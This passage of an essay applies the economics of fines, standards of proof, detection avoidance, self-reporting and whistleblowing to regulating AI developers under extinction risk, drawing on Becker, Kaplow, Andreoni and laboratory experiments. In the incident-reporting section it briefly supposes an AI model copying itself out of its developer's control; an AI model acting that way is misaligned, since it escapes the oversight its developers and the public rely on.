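If extinction is an infinite loss, any reduction in its probability seems to justify any number of false convictions. Treating the loss as finite leads to almost the same conclusion. A violation that adds a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction does $82 trillion of expected harm to people now alive. Preventing it would seem to justify wrongly destroying 8,000 companies worth $10 billion each.

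*How to Be Reasonable*, a post by the economist Steve Landsburg on the blog The Big Questions, presents a simple model in which harsher punishment justifies weaker proof. Each crime has N suspects, one of whom is guilty, and the evidence against each is equally strong. The court must convict all of them or none. If offenders' gains are spread evenly between zero and the victim's loss, the court should convict both suspects if there are two and the punishment is at least two-thirds of the victim's loss, and all ten if there are ten and the punishment is at least 95 percent of the loss. A heavy punishment deters so many crimes that few trials take place.

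In this model, the court should also accept weaker evidence when the harm is greater but the offender's gain and the punishment stay the same, because each deterred crime prevents more harm. Landsburg warns that the model is too simple to give useful cutoffs. If the strength of the evidence varies between cases, a court can deter some crime by convicting only when the evidence is strong.

Kaplow shows why greater harm does not always justify weaker proof. In his simplest model, people choose between a harmful act and a harmless one that a court might mistake for it. Deterrence depends on the gap between the conviction rates for guilty and innocent people, which is 1 − a − c in Png's condition. The best standard of proof maximizes this gap, whatever the size of the harm. Even an infinite harm would not justify a weaker standard, because weakening it would reduce deterrence.

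The table gives invented conviction rates for developers that come before a court. It keeps p at 0.2 and the fine at $10 billion.

| Standard of proof | Conviction rate for violators | Conviction rate for compliant developers | Extra expected fine for violating | Expected fine for complying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 50% | 1% | $980 million | $20 million |
| Moderate | 80% | 10% | $1.4 billion | $200 million |
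| Weak | 95% | 40% | $1.1 billion | $800 million |
| No proof required | 100% | 100% | $0 | $2 billion |

Suppose two developers could each gain $1.2 billion by breaking the law. One's lawful business is worth $3 billion, and the other's is worth $500 million. Under the moderate standard, both obey. Under the weak standard, the more profitable developer breaks the law because doing so adds only $1.1 billion to its expected fine. The other leaves the industry because, even if it obeyed, its expected fine would exceed the value of its business. The outcome is the same when the court requires no proof.

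Legal systems do not always choose the standard of proof that deters best. *Deterrence vs Judicial Error* argues that the usual common-law standard may come close, while the higher civil-law standard gives more weight to avoiding mistakes. Kaplow disputes that the familiar "more likely than not" test maximises deterrence. The test's result depends on how many guilty and innocent people come before the court, while deterrence depends on how the standard changes the chances that guilty and innocent people are convicted.

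In Kaplow's fuller model, some people choose between a harmful act and doing nothing, while others choose between a harmless act and doing nothing. The best standard of proof balances the benefit of deterring the first group against the loss from discouraging the second. Greater harm justifies a lower standard in this model, while more opportunities for harmless activity justify a higher one. If the harm is infinite, a court should convict on almost no evidence, because people who do nothing are safe from conviction.

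An AI developer can break the law, comply or leave the industry, so neither model fits exactly. Convicting everyone would prevent violations only if it made every developer leave or close. A state that wanted this could ban the industry without convicting innocent companies.

### More detection and more careful courts

A state that wants more deterrence can look harder for violations instead of weakening the standard of proof. In the table, the moderate standard provides $1.4 billion of deterrence. The strict standard matches this if p rises from 0.2 to about 0.29, and it cuts a compliant developer's expected fine from $200 million to about $29 million. Weaker proof saves money on inspections but discourages more lawful work. For a risk of extinction, the extra inspections would probably cost little compared with the harm.

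The state could also keep p at 0.2 and raise the fine to about $14.3 billion, with the same results. Kaplow therefore finds that concern for innocent people can be a reason for higher penalties, because higher penalties let the state require stronger proof. This assumes that developers can pay and are not risk averse.

The risk to innocent developers also depends on how cases reach court. Kaplow's *On the Optimal Burden of Proof* compares random audits, monitoring, and investigations that begin after a known violation. Random audits put innocent developers at risk even if nobody breaks the law. With investigations, better deterrence also protects the innocent, because fewer violations lead to fewer searches for a culprit. Raising the standard of proof can then backfire by encouraging violations and so causing more investigations.

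Rasmusen (1995), in *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm*, finds that greater harm can justify both heavier penalties and more careful courts. In the model, a heavier penalty reduces crime but makes each false conviction more costly. Courts can spend more on avoiding such mistakes. The state minimises:

number of crimes × (harm + cost of false convictions + cost of court care)

In Rasmusen's example, a light penalty deters casual offenders, but only a very heavy one deters serious offenders. Penalties in between deter few additional crimes. When the harm per crime rises from 15 to 16 units, the best penalty jumps from 3.2 to 21.9, as does the best level of spending per crime on court care. The number of crimes falls from about 66 to about 4, but the total cost of false convictions more than doubles.

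The jump depends on this pattern of deterrence, which may not hold for AI developers. If it does hold, the harm from extinction would far exceed the level at which the penalty jumps. The state should then impose heavy penalties but also spend heavily on avoiding mistakes.

### When careful developers leave

False convictions can themselves increase the risk of extinction if they drive out developers that make AI safer. A careful company might discover safety methods that its competitors copy, or take customers away from a more reckless one. Weaker proof reduces the overall risk only if:

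violations prevented × risk from each violation > careful developers lost × risk from each departure

As with graded penalties, the value assigned to extinction cancels out, because violations and the loss of careful developers both add to extinction risk. Kaplow makes the same point about criminal trials, where higher stakes make both false acquittals and false convictions worse. If a violation adds a one-in-1,000 risk and losing a careful developer adds a one-in-10,000 risk, accepting weaker proof lowers the overall risk only if it drives out fewer than ten careful developers for each violation it prevents.

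Careful developers may also be the most likely to leave. In the original example, a compliant developer has a 2 percent chance of false conviction. A developer that worries about ruin may take this risk seriously, while an overconfident one ignores it. But if competition encourages developers to rush, having fewer of them could make AI safer.

Lowering the standard of proof could also make violations harder to detect. In the comments on The Big Questions, readers argued that people obey the law largely because they consider it legitimate, and that unfair verdicts discourage witnesses from helping the police. An engineer who expects a court to punish an innocent employer may not report a worrying test result. If such reluctance cut the probability of detection, p, from 0.2 to 0.1, it would halve deterrence. Another reader pointed out that convicting an innocent suspect can end the search for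 the actual offender.

### Stopping a project without punishing the developer

Evidence too weak to justify a punishment can still be enough to stop a dangerous project. Kaplow treats licences and court orders separately because their main purpose is to control future conduct. He compares these decisions to a doctor's choice about surgery. The doctor weighs the benefit if the patient is ill against the harm if the patient is healthy, without requiring the illness to be more likely than not.

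Suppose an AI model would be worth $50 billion if it were safe, but would add a one-in-a-thousand risk of extinction if it were dangerous. The expected harm from the dangerous version is $82 trillion, so the state should refuse permission if the chance that the model is dangerous exceeds about 0.06 percent. Punishing the developer on such weak evidence would do little to deter others, because companies with safe models could expect to be punished too.

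An innocent developer that is refused permission may lose its project, though it keeps its other assets, and the state can reverse the decision if better tests show that the model is safe. But if extinction counted as an infinite loss, the state would have to refuse every project with any chance of causing it.

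## How a larger penalty can lower the chance of punishment

Becker's argument assumes that a state can set the fine, f, and the chance of punishment, p, separately. But a larger fine may change how judges, offenders and witnesses act. A $1 billion fine that courts impose in 90 percent of proven cases has an expected value of $900 million. If courts impose a $10 billion fine in only 5 percent of proven cases, its expected value is $500 million, so the larger fine deters less.

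### Courts that dislike heavy penalties

*Reasonable Doubt and the Optimal Magnitude of Fines* (Andreoni, 1991) explains why courts might convict less often as penalties grow. A heavier penalty makes it worse to convict an innocent person, but no worse to clear a guilty one, so judges and juries demand more proof. Imposing the maximal penalty for every violation can then encourage crime.

*Criminal procedure*, a set of lecture notes from the Prague University of Economics and Business, works through the model. Let v₁ be the judge's regret at convicting an innocent developer and v₂ the regret at clearing a guilty one. The judge convicts if the probability of guilt, given the evidence, is at least:

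v₁ / (v₁ + v₂)

If that probability is equally likely to take any value from 0 to 1, the chance of conviction is 1 minus this threshold.

The table compares two judges who would both regret clearing a violator as much as wrongly fining a developer $1 billion. One judge's regret at a false conviction grows in proportion to the fine, while the other's grows with the square of the fine, so doubling the fine quadruples the regret. The expected fine is for a violator already before the court.

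| Fine | Proportional regret: proof required | Expected fine | Squared regret: proof required | Expected fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500 million | 33% | $333 million | 20% | $400 million |
| $1 billion | 50% | $500 million | 50% | $500 million |
| $2 billion | 67% | $667 million | 80% | $400 million |
| $10 billion | 91% | $909 million | 99% | $99 million |

A larger fine always deters more with the proportional judge, though the expected fine can never exceed $1 billion, while with the other judge deterrence peaks at a fine of $1 billion and then collapses. According to *Criminal procedure*, a large enough penalty will backfire if the judge is more risk averse than the offender. This could easily be true of a judge deciding a case against a company whose shareholders also own many other companies. But according to the notes, the model proves only that such penalties exist, not that any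 real penalty is that high.

The threshold also depends on v₂. Clearing a guilty person is a worse mistake when the violation is graver, so judges should then accept weaker proof. Andreoni concludes that fines should rise with the severity of the offence. This is a reason to grade penalties even if offenders never choose between violations. A judge who fully counted the expected harm from extinction would hardly hesitate to impose any fine. But a judge may find it hard to feel strongly about a one-in-a-million risk of something that has never happened, while the ruin of a company and its employees is easy to imagine.

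Better evidence lets a state use heavier penalties. Feess and Wohlschlegel (2009), in *Why higher punishment may reduce deterrence*, find that the penalty with the strongest deterrent effect tends to rise with the quality of the legal system. A court may therefore be willing to impose a very large fine for exceeding a limit on training computation, but not for releasing a model whose danger experts dispute.

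Courts also have to consider how common violations are. *The Impact of Fine Size and Uncertainty on Punishment and Deterrence* (Feess, Schildberg-Hörisch and colleagues, 2015) models a setting in which an accident can look exactly like a violation. Suppose a tenth of compliant developers have such an accident. If 20 percent of developers break the law, 29 percent of the suspects are innocent. If only 5 percent do, 66 percent are innocent, so a careful judge becomes more reluctant to convict as deterrence starts to work. If lenient courts instead let violations spread, suspects are more likely to be guilty and convictions become easier. Higher fines always make convictions rarer in this model, but violations may rise or fall.

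Officially, the size of the penalty should not affect the verdict. Baumann and Friehe (2015) note in *Proof Beyond a Reasonable Doubt* that New York's jury instructions mention only the quality of the evidence. Laboratory tests have given mixed results on whether people follow that principle (see the next section).

A court can also avoid a severe penalty by convicting the offender of something less serious. Garoupa (2018), in *Optimal Magnitude & Probability of Fines when Courts Dislike Punishment*, asks how much a state should then spend on detection. Suppose a crime does 100 units of harm and the maximal fine is 2,000. Catching 5 percent of offenders makes the expected fine equal to the harm. If courts refuse to impose more than 500, the state would have to catch 20 percent for the two to be equal. But detection is expensive, and Garoupa finds the best rate could be below 10 percent, which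 would leave an expected fine of less than half the harm.

The usual advice to make up for smaller fines with more detection holds when the expected fine is already close to the harm. When the expected fine is far below the harm, Garoupa's *Optimal Magnitude and Probability of Fines* (2000) shows that the fine and the detection rate may have to rise or fall together. In the extreme case, where offenders own nothing, catching them has no deterrent effect. This reasoning applies poorly to AI, because a state that discovers a dangerous project can stop it, so detection would be worth paying for even if courts never imposed a fine.

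### Offenders who try to avoid detection

A larger fine discourages violations but also encourages those who still commit them to spend more on not getting caught. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, calls this the detection avoidance principle. Because society gains nothing from that spending, the maximal fine is not always best, as Malik (1990) finds in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*.

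Suppose the state would catch 20 percent of violators that did not try to hide, and that a violator spending x hundred million dollars on concealment reduces its chance of getting caught to 20 percent divided by (1 + x). Under a $1 billion fine, the violator does best to spend about $41 million, which lowers that chance to 14 percent. Under a $10 billion fine, it does best to spend about $347 million, and the chance falls to 4.5 percent. Counting both concealment and the expected fine, breaking the law costs the violator $183 million under the smaller fine and $794 million under the larger one, so a fine ten times as large provides only about four times the deterrence.

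In this example, a larger fine can't make violating more attractive, even if it leads the violator to spend more on concealment. The violator would have been better off spending the same amount under the smaller fine. Courts' reluctance, by contrast, lowers the chance of punishment without the violator having to spend anything.

Jensen, Kvaloy and colleagues (2013) show that when offenders also choose how serious a crime to commit, a tougher penalty can lead to a worse crime, because offenders who have made themselves harder to detect have less reason to hold back. In their model of price fixing, a higher fine can lead a cartel to overcharge its customers more. Nussim and Tabbach (2009), in *Deterrence and avoidance*, also find that heavier punishment or more enforcement may increase crime. An AI developer that had already paid to keep a training run secret might likewise make the model larger.

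When the risk is extinction, the lost detection matters far more than the money wasted on concealment. In the example above, raising the fine to $10 billion increases the share of violators that escape detection from about 86 to 96 percent. If the state can stop every project it finds, the remaining danger comes from undetected projects, and the larger fine reduces their number only if it deters at least a tenth of the developers that would have broken the law under the smaller one.

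*Detection avoidance and deterrence* (Langlais, 2006) finds that maximal fines are still the best policy if efforts to avoid detection respond more to the frequency of punishment than to its severity. But in that model, harsher policies can lead to fewer arrests and more crimes.

Sanchirico considers punishing concealment relatively ineffective because it also encourages offenders to hide their concealment. He prefers to design investigations and rules of evidence so that cover-ups fail, partly by exploiting how hard it is for a group to keep colluding. His argument weakens the case for relying on an extra fine for deceiving inspectors, as in the ladder of AI penalties described earlier. Tabbach and Nussim's *Controlling Avoidance* finds that regulating avoidance beforehand, where feasible, reduces the incentive to engage in it. For example, a state could require developers to file records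 of large training runs with an outside body before any investigation begins.

*Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections* finds that the best fine is the largest possible when inspections are a surprise, but may be lower when the regulator announces them.

### Lower penalties for developers that report themselves

A state can also encourage violators to come forward. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show how to do this without weakening deterrence. A risk-neutral violator that stays silent has an expected fine of pf, so it will report itself if the reduced fine, r, is no larger:

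r ≤ pf

If f is $10 billion and p is 0.2, the reduced fine can be $2 billion. Breaking the law costs $2 billion on average whether or not the developer reports, so deterrence stays the same.

The state saves money because it does not have to inspect developers that have confessed. Suppose there are 100 developers, 30 of them break the law, and each inspection costs $10 million. Without self-reporting, inspecting a fifth of all developers costs $200 million. If the 30 violators report themselves, inspecting a fifth of the remaining 70 costs $140 million. Risk-averse violators also benefit from paying a known amount instead of risking ruin.

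The savings depend on how the state finds violations. If the police know that a crime has occurred but not who did it, a confession ends the search. But a police officer watching a road has to stay there even if some drivers report themselves. Similarly, monitoring data centers would cost about as much after a few developers had confessed as before.

To make reporting worthwhile, the state must forgive at least 80 percent of the fine when p is 0.2, and at least 95 percent when p is 0.05. Kaplow and Shavell observe that real discounts are often too small to do this.

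Enormous fines further discourage companies from reporting themselves, because a discount may be worth nothing to a company that still can't pay the reduced fine. Suppose a company worth $4 billion faces an $820 billion fine, which is halved if it reports itself. It would still owe $410 billion, so reporting would certainly cost it everything, whereas staying silent would carry only a 20 percent chance of that. For reporting to cost no more than silence on average, the reduced fine has to be at most 20 percent of what the company can lose, or $800 million.

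Courts' reluctance to impose large fines also reduces what violators will pay to settle. A violator with a 5 percent chance of having to pay a $10 billion fine will pay at most $500 million to settle, while one with a 90 percent chance of having to pay a $1 billion fine will pay up to $900 million. Kaplow and Shavell also note that if a self-reporting scheme worked so well that every violator confessed, anyone an inspector still accused would be innocent. If judges knew this, they might stop convicting, and violators could then safely stay silent.

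### Reporting AI incidents

Early reports can also reduce the harm. Polinsky and Shavell give the example of an oil spill, which is easier to contain if the authorities hear about it quickly. An AI developer that discovers its model has copied itself out of the company's control may be the only one that knows. A prompt warning that removed a one-in-a-million risk of extinction would be worth $82 billion to people now alive, far more than the state could collect from most developers.

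If a developer obeyed the law and an incident still happened, the state should fine it only for hiding the incident. American law on hazardous substances already punishes failure to report a release separately from the release itself. When a violation caused the incident, the developer should pay a reduced fine if it reports the incident and the maximal fine if it stays silent. Laws that require incident reports, which a later section describes, do not by themselves make reporting the better choice for the developer.

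The earliest self-reports should get the largest reduction in penalty. Kaplow and Shavell suggest a large reduction for someone who confesses when the police have little evidence, and a small reduction once they have a strong case. The same approach would reward an AI developer for reporting an incident before it spreads.

Setting the reduced fine is harder when developers have different chances of getting caught. Suppose the full fine is $10 billion, and one developer has a 30 percent chance of getting caught while another has a 5 percent chance. A reduced fine of $2 billion persuades only the first developer to come forward. Cutting it to $500 million persuades both, but it also makes breaking the law less costly for the first developer. That developer might then commit violations it would otherwise have avoided.

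As with graded penalties, if prompt reporting removes nine-tenths of the risk, the lower fine reduces overall risk as long as it leads fewer than nine developers to break the law for each one it leads to report. A severe penalty for reported incidents would make sense only if early warnings were much less useful than this.

Developers can report only what they know. Kaplow and Shavell mention firms that do not realize they are using a regulated chemical. Heavily fining a developer for every incident it discovers could discourage it from looking, so the state may also have to require monitoring.

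### Rewards and protection for whistleblowers

Employees can report a violation when their company does not. Robert Innes's 2001 article, which Sanchirico cites, studied self-reporting by violators that can also spend money to avoid detection. A developer that expects its engineers to report a violation has less to gain from that spending and more reason to report first. *Optimal Fines in the Era of Whistleblowers* argues that rewarding whistleblowers makes self-reporting more likely, and that fines on individual managers may then become effective too.

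A larger fine can raise the chance of detection if whistleblowers receive a share of it. Suppose an engineer would lose $10 million in future earnings by reporting a violation, the reward is 10 percent of the fine, and the chance of conviction is one half. Reporting pays if the fine is more than $200 million. But courts may be less willing to convict when the fine is larger, which can reduce the expected reward. If the chance of conviction is 90 percent with a $1 billion fine, the expected reward is $90 million. If raising the fine to $10 billion cuts that chance to 5 percent, the expected reward falls to $50 million. An engineer may also hesitate to report a violation if the fine would close the company and put colleagues out of work.

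Rewards can encourage false accusations. Polinsky and Shavell point out that law enforcers have more reason to frame innocent people when the state pays them for each violation they report. In the *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* model, paying a monitor more for each detection can also lead to less monitoring and more misbehavior if the monitor already cares strongly about preventing crime.

Protecting whistleblowers from retaliation is safer because it does not pay anyone to make an accusation. If legal protection reduced the engineer's loss from $10 million to $1 million, the engineer would profit from reporting whenever the fine exceeded $20 million. The state could then rely on smaller fines, which courts might be more willing to impose.

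### Moving to a more lenient country

A developer can also escape a heavy fine by leaving the regulatory system. In *Certainty & Severity of Sanctions*, Raskolnikov and Dari-Mattiacci (2021) point out that people can often stay out of such a system instead of obeying or breaking its rules. This option can reverse some standard results about the probability and size of penalties.

Suppose a developer would gain $1.2 billion from a forbidden training run, and the expected fine is $2 billion. If moving to a country that allows the run costs $500 million, the developer moves and still gains $700 million. Raising the fine will not change its decision. A fine can deter only runs that would gain the developer less than the cost of moving.

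Very high fines may also drive out careful developers. At the error rates in the previous section, a compliant developer facing a $30 billion fine expects to lose $600 million by staying, so it too would rather spend $500 million to move. The country it leaves can no longer inspect its work but remains exposed to any risk of extinction.

Making it more expensive to leave would work better than raising the fine. If a country barred its residents from buying from developers that broke its rules abroad, a developer with $5 billion of profits from those customers would give up $5.5 billion by leaving. An agreement between countries could remove the lenient destination.

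### When a larger fine still increases the expected penalty

All these responses matter for the expected penalty, pf, through their effect on p. Economists measure such effects with an elasticity, which here is the percentage fall in p when the fine rises by 1 percent. If the elasticity is e, a small increase in the fine changes the expected penalty at the rate:

p(1 − e)

The expected penalty rises only if e is less than 1, meaning the chance of punishment falls by a smaller percentage than the fine rises. In the earlier table, e is always below 1 for the proportional judge. For the other judge, e reaches 1 at a fine of $1 billion, where the expected fine peaks.

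For large changes, comparing the expected penalties directly is easier. A tenfold increase in the fine raises the expected penalty only if the chance of punishment stays above a tenth of what it was. If courts impose a $1 billion fine 90 percent of the time, a $10 billion fine has a higher expected value only if they impose it more than 9 percent of the time.

Several small responses to a larger fine can together lower the expected penalty. Suppose a 10 percent larger fine makes employees less willing to talk, which cuts detection by 4 percent, and makes courts more cautious, which cuts convictions by 7 percent. Neither response alone would cancel out the increase, but together they lower the expected penalty by about 2 percent.

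The condition is an imperfect test of deterrence because it leaves out concealment spending and risk aversion. What a violator spends on concealment also makes breaking the law less attractive, even though it is not part of the fine. A risk-averse violator, such as a salaried researcher who fears ruin, may respond to a severe penalty even when e is above 1.

If a company cannot pay a larger fine, raising the fine adds nothing to what its owners can lose. The increase will therefore deter them less if it lowers p, the chance of punishment, even slightly, for example by making one judge or witness hesitate.

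## Laboratory experiments on fines, detection and error

Theory cannot settle how much courts' reluctance weakens a large fine. Police and court records are little help because they do not show how many violators escaped or how many convicted people were innocent. In a laboratory, researchers know who broke the rules. They can also change the fine, f, and the chance of detection, p, separately, so they can tell which one caused a change in behavior. But the participants, mostly students, commit only tiny crimes, such as taking a few euros from a charity or from each other.

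### Do larger fines make judges more reluctant?

In 2015, Feess and colleagues ran an experiment with 144 people in Bonn. They paired each potential thief with a judge, gave both €4.80, and set aside another €4.80 for a children's charity. The potential thief could take the charity's money. In some rounds, money the potential thief left alone had a 50 percent chance of disappearing anyway. The judge saw only that the money was gone and decided whether to impose a fine, which was €2.40 in some rounds and €7.20 in others. Judges earned the same whatever they decided.

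In half of the sessions, judges said whether they would punish given each possible number of thefts, from zero to all 12 potential thieves in the room taking the money. In the other half, potential thieves said whether they would take the money given each possible number of judges who would punish. The answers show how each side reacts to a larger fine when the other side's behavior stays the same, and how it reacts when the other side's behavior changes too. The table gives the results for rounds in which money could disappear by chance.

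| | €2.40 fine | €7.20 fine |
|---|---|---|
| Judges who punish if 9 of 12 people steal | 79% | 76% |
| Judges who punish, given how many people actually steal | 79% | 49% |
| People who steal if 7 of 12 judges punish | 34% | 12% |
| People who steal, given how many judges actually punish | 34% | 27% |

When the fine tripled, the share of judges who punished fell from 58 to 31 percent in these sessions, but a thief's expected fine still rose from €1.40 to about €2.20. Tripling the fine cut theft by 7 percentage points. It would have cut theft by 22 points if judges had kept punishing at the same rate, so their reluctance removed about two-thirds of the extra deterrence.

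Most of the judges' reluctance came from the drop in theft rather than from the fine itself. In the sessions where judges gave conditional answers, about nine of 12 people stole under the small fine and five under the large one, so the share of innocent people among the suspects rose from about 13 to 39 percent. The direct effect of the fine was a drop from 79 to 76 percent, or one or two judges out of about 34. When all their answers are taken together, however, judges were significantly more reluctant under the larger fine.

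Theft fell much further in those sessions, from 78 to 44 percent, perhaps because people there had to guess what the judges would do. Potential thieves in the other sessions expected the number of punishing judges to fall from about six to five, but it fell from seven to fewer than four. A heavy fine may therefore deter people who have not yet noticed how rarely courts impose it, though a company with good lawyers would probably notice.

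Better evidence deterred theft far more than larger fines did. When money could not disappear by chance, theft fell from 34 to 3 percent under the small fine and from 27 to 6 percent under the large one.

Judges also differed widely in how often they punished. In an earlier experiment with 192 people, Feess and colleagues found that a fifth of judges never punished anyone and 4 percent always did.

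### Judges who look only at the evidence

Baumann and Friehe found little sign that the size of the penalty affects verdicts. They put 504 people into groups of three. The first person could gain €2 by taking money from the second, who then lost €4 or €8, depending on the group. The third saw a colored ball and decided whether to deduct a penalty, also €4 or €8, from the first. A black ball suggested guilt and a white ball innocence, and this signal was between 60 and 100 percent reliable.

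Participants punished in 65 percent of cases after a black ball and in 18 percent after a white one, and they relied on the ball more when it was more reliable. Neither the penalty nor the harm had a statistically significant effect on their decisions.

The results may differ because each judge in Baumann and Friehe's experiment saw only one penalty, while judges in the experiment by Feess and colleagues saw two and could compare them. Baumann and Friehe's experiment could also have missed a modest effect, since only 30 to 55 judges faced each combination of penalty and harm. When the harm was low, guilty people did escape punishment more often under the heavier penalty. A judge asked to impose a record fine on an AI developer would know how large earlier fines had been, so the experiment by Feess and colleagues is the closer comparison.

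The people who could take money responded to how likely punishment was but not to how severe it was. When the harm was high, the heavier penalty seemed to increase taking, though this result was only marginally significant.

Doubling the harm did not make judges accept weaker evidence. If judges in AI cases behaved the same way, they would not accept weaker evidence because the danger was greater. But how judges treat a loss of €8 is weak evidence of how they would treat a risk to everyone alive.

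### False convictions and false acquittals

Png's condition implies that punishing the innocent and failing to punish the guilty weaken deterrence equally if offenders are risk neutral. Rizzolli and Stanca (2012) tested this in *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* with 192 students in Milan. Each had €10 and could steal €10 from someone else, at the risk of a €10 fine. When there were no mistakes, every thief paid the fine and gained nothing by stealing, but 29 percent stole anyway.

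In the first study, with 48 students, 81 percent stole when half of all thieves escaped the fine, and 87 percent stole when half of all honest people had to pay it. In the second, with 144 students, the figures were 75 and 92 percent, or 27 and 33 people out of 36. The expected gain from stealing was €5 in each case, so false convictions seemed to weaken deterrence more than missed thefts did.

Risk aversion explains the difference. Stealing left a player €10 better off half the time under either kind of mistake. In those cases, an honest player would have ended up with nothing under false convictions but with €10 under false acquittals.

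To check this explanation, the researchers changed the starting amounts. When players started with nothing and half of thieves escaped, 94 percent stole. When players started with €20 and the court fined half of honest players, 78 percent stole. The theft rate depended on how poor an honest player might end up rather than on which mistake the court made. False convictions may therefore weaken deterrence most among small developers, which a mistaken fine could ruin.

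Rizzolli and Tremewan's *Hard labor in the lab* (2018) compared a severe court with a lenient one. The severe court punished 90 percent of thieves and 50 percent of honest people, while the lenient court punished 50 percent of thieves and 10 percent of honest people. In both, stealing raised the chance of punishment by 40 percentage points, so a risk-neutral person should respond to both courts in the same way.

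The experiment also compared fines with forced work. All 146 participants first did a tedious computer task, moving 96 sliders to the middle of their lines, and then said how much they would pay to avoid doing it again. They could later steal up to €5 from someone else. As punishment, some had to repeat the task and the others paid a fine equal to the amount they had named, which averaged €1.72.

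| Punishment | Stole with no court | Stole with lenient court | Stole with severe court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine | 66% | 57% | 56% |
| Forced work | 75% | 63% | 49% |

With fines, the two courts deterred almost equally, contrary to what Rizzolli and Stanca found. The fines may have been too small for risk aversion to matter. Other experiments also had conflicting results. Rizzolli and Tremewan cite one on contributions to a shared fund, in which false convictions and false acquittals did equal damage, and one on employment, in which false convictions did more.

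Forced work under the severe court deterred 30 percent of participants, compared with 16 or 17 percent under each of the other arrangements. Rizzolli and Tremewan suggest that this combination expresses stronger disapproval of theft, although the experiment did not measure disapproval directly. If they are right, prison might deter AI researchers more than a fine the researchers consider equally bad, but a few minutes of moving sliders is weak evidence for that.

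The punishment was the same whether someone stole €1 or €5, and those who still stole tended to take more than thieves did without a court. Under the severe court with forced work, every thief took the full €5. The theory of marginal deterrence predicts this for a flat penalty, but some of the increase may have occurred because the people who stopped stealing were those who would have stolen only a little.

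### Weak penalties that increase theft

A penalty can also make people feel less guilty about breaking a rule. In *An experimental test of the deterrence hypothesis*, Hörisch and Strassmair (2008) studied this with 258 students in Mannheim. Half of them had €7.50 and could take any amount from a partner who had €13.50. If caught, they lost whatever they had taken and paid a fine. The table shows how much people took in their first round.

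| Chance of detection | Fine | Expected gain from taking everything | Average amount taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | None | €13.50 | €9.75 |
| 60% | €0.90 | €4.86 | €10.17 |
| 50% | €3.75 | €4.88 | €10.47 |
| 60% | €3.00 | €3.60 | €12.25 |
| 70% | €6.00 | −€0.15 | €9.38 |
| 80% | €6.00 | −€2.10 | €3.67 |

Students took more from their partners as the penalties became moderately strong, and taking fell well below its original level only when stealing meant a clear expected loss. With no penalty, about half of the students took all or nearly all of what they could, while the rest left their partners more. The penalties seem to have weakened this second group's sense of fairness. Of ten students who held back without a penalty, five took more under a weak one.

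The effect may outlast the penalty. After the researchers removed a weak penalty, people who had faced it took an average of €12.20, compared with €9.75 among those who had never faced one. This difference was only marginally significant.

Only 18 people faced the €3 fine in their first round, so the increase to €12.25 is uncertain. The instructions also avoided moral language. Hörisch and Strassmair repeated part of the experiment with 70 more people, this time using the words "stealing" and "penalty", and the €3 fine no longer produced a significant increase in the first round. But when the fine followed a round with no penalty, more than 30 percent of people switched from taking part of the money to taking all of it. A law against dangerous AI work would presumably condemn that work openly, which might limit the damage from a weak fine.

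### Larger fines or more detection

Becker's argument for rare but very large fines assumes that people respond only to the expected penalty. Friesen (2009), in *Certainty of Punishment versus Severity of Punishment*, tested this with 139 students in Brisbane, who earned about 30 Australian dollars each. In each of 30 rounds, they either paid to comply with a regulation or risked an inspection and a fine. Friesen varied the inspection rate and the fine while keeping the expected fine the same.

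In six of the ten comparisons where complying cost more than the expected fine, students complied more often if inspections were rare and fines were large. Compliance did not change significantly in two comparisons and was lower in the other two. On average, raising the inspection rate by one percentage point, and cutting the fine to match, reduced the chance of compliance by slightly less than one percentage point.

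Risk aversion again fits the result. In separate choices between gambles, 83 percent of the students were risk averse, and the more risk-averse students complied more often. The results were mixed when complying cost less than the expected fine. In theory, risk-averse people always comply in that case, so changing the combination of fine and detection probability should make no difference.

Other people may respond differently. Friesen describes Block and Gerety's price-fixing experiment, in which students reacted more to larger fines, while prisoners reacted more to a higher chance of detection. Hörisch and Strassmair found no significant difference between two weak penalties that combined detection and fines differently but left almost the same expected gain.

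Mahasuweerachai and SrungBoonmee (2021) note that experiments on the question have given mixed results. In their experiment, people reported their own scores on a five-minute quiz, which gave them a chance to cheat. Changing the severity of the punishment did not change the scores people reported.

### From students to companies

The finding that poor evidence weakens deterrence is the most likely to apply to companies. Companies probably weigh the expected penalties in Png's condition more carefully than students do. In the Bonn experiment with the charity, better evidence discouraged theft and, when the fine was larger, made judges more willing to punish.

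Judges could also be reluctant to punish companies, since a person still has to make the decision, but the strength of that reluctance is much harder to predict. A judge who wrongly closes an AI company could put thousands of people out of work, which is far more harm than a student does by wrongly imposing a €7.20 fine. Real judges also have training, colleagues and a duty to explain their decisions, any of which might make them more consistent.

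Friesen's results are more relevant to managers than to shareholders, who can spread their risks. She argues that students are suitable subjects for research on regulation because many will later make these decisions in their jobs. Managers who could lose their careers may, like the students, fear a rare but severe penalty.

The loss of moral restraint may matter more for employees than for the company as a whole. An engineer who refuses to skip a safety test because it would be wrong might become more willing to skip it if a small fine made the violation seem like an ordinary business cost. The experiments did not test this with people who work together or take orders from an employer.

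None of the experiments involved a catastrophic harm or a penalty that could ruin someone outside the laboratory. The detection rates in Hörisch and Strassmair's game were at least 50 percent whenever there was a penalty, so we cannot tell from their results whether an enormous fine would deter a developer with a 1 percent chance of getting caught.

The delay before punishment may also affect deterrence. Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, describe their study as the first controlled experiment on how quickly formal punishment follows an offence. Students in a laboratory usually learn the outcome within an hour or so, whereas an AI developer could profit from an unlawful model for years before a court imposed a fine.

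## Field evidence on severe penalties

Real penalties can be thousands of times larger than those in laboratory experiments, and offenders live under threat of them for years. But governments rarely change penalties at random, so researchers have to look for people or companies that faced different penalties for reasons unrelated to their own behavior.

### California's three-strikes law

In 1994, California adopted the harshest of the American "three strikes" laws, which lengthen sentences for repeat offenders. Someone with one earlier conviction for a serious or violent felony (a "strike") faced double the usual sentence for any new felony. Someone with two strikes faced 25 years to life, even if the new felony was minor. Because the penalty for people with two strikes hardly varied with the seriousness of the new felony, the theory of marginal deterrence predicts that they would commit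 fewer crimes but that a larger share of those crimes would be serious.

Iyengar (2008), in *I'd Rather Be Hanged for a Sheep than a Lamb*, reports both effects. Using records of people arrested in Los Angeles, San Francisco and San Diego between 1990 and 1999, she compared people who had committed the same crimes in different orders, before and after the law. She took the order to determine how many strikes each person had. The table gives her estimates in percentage points.

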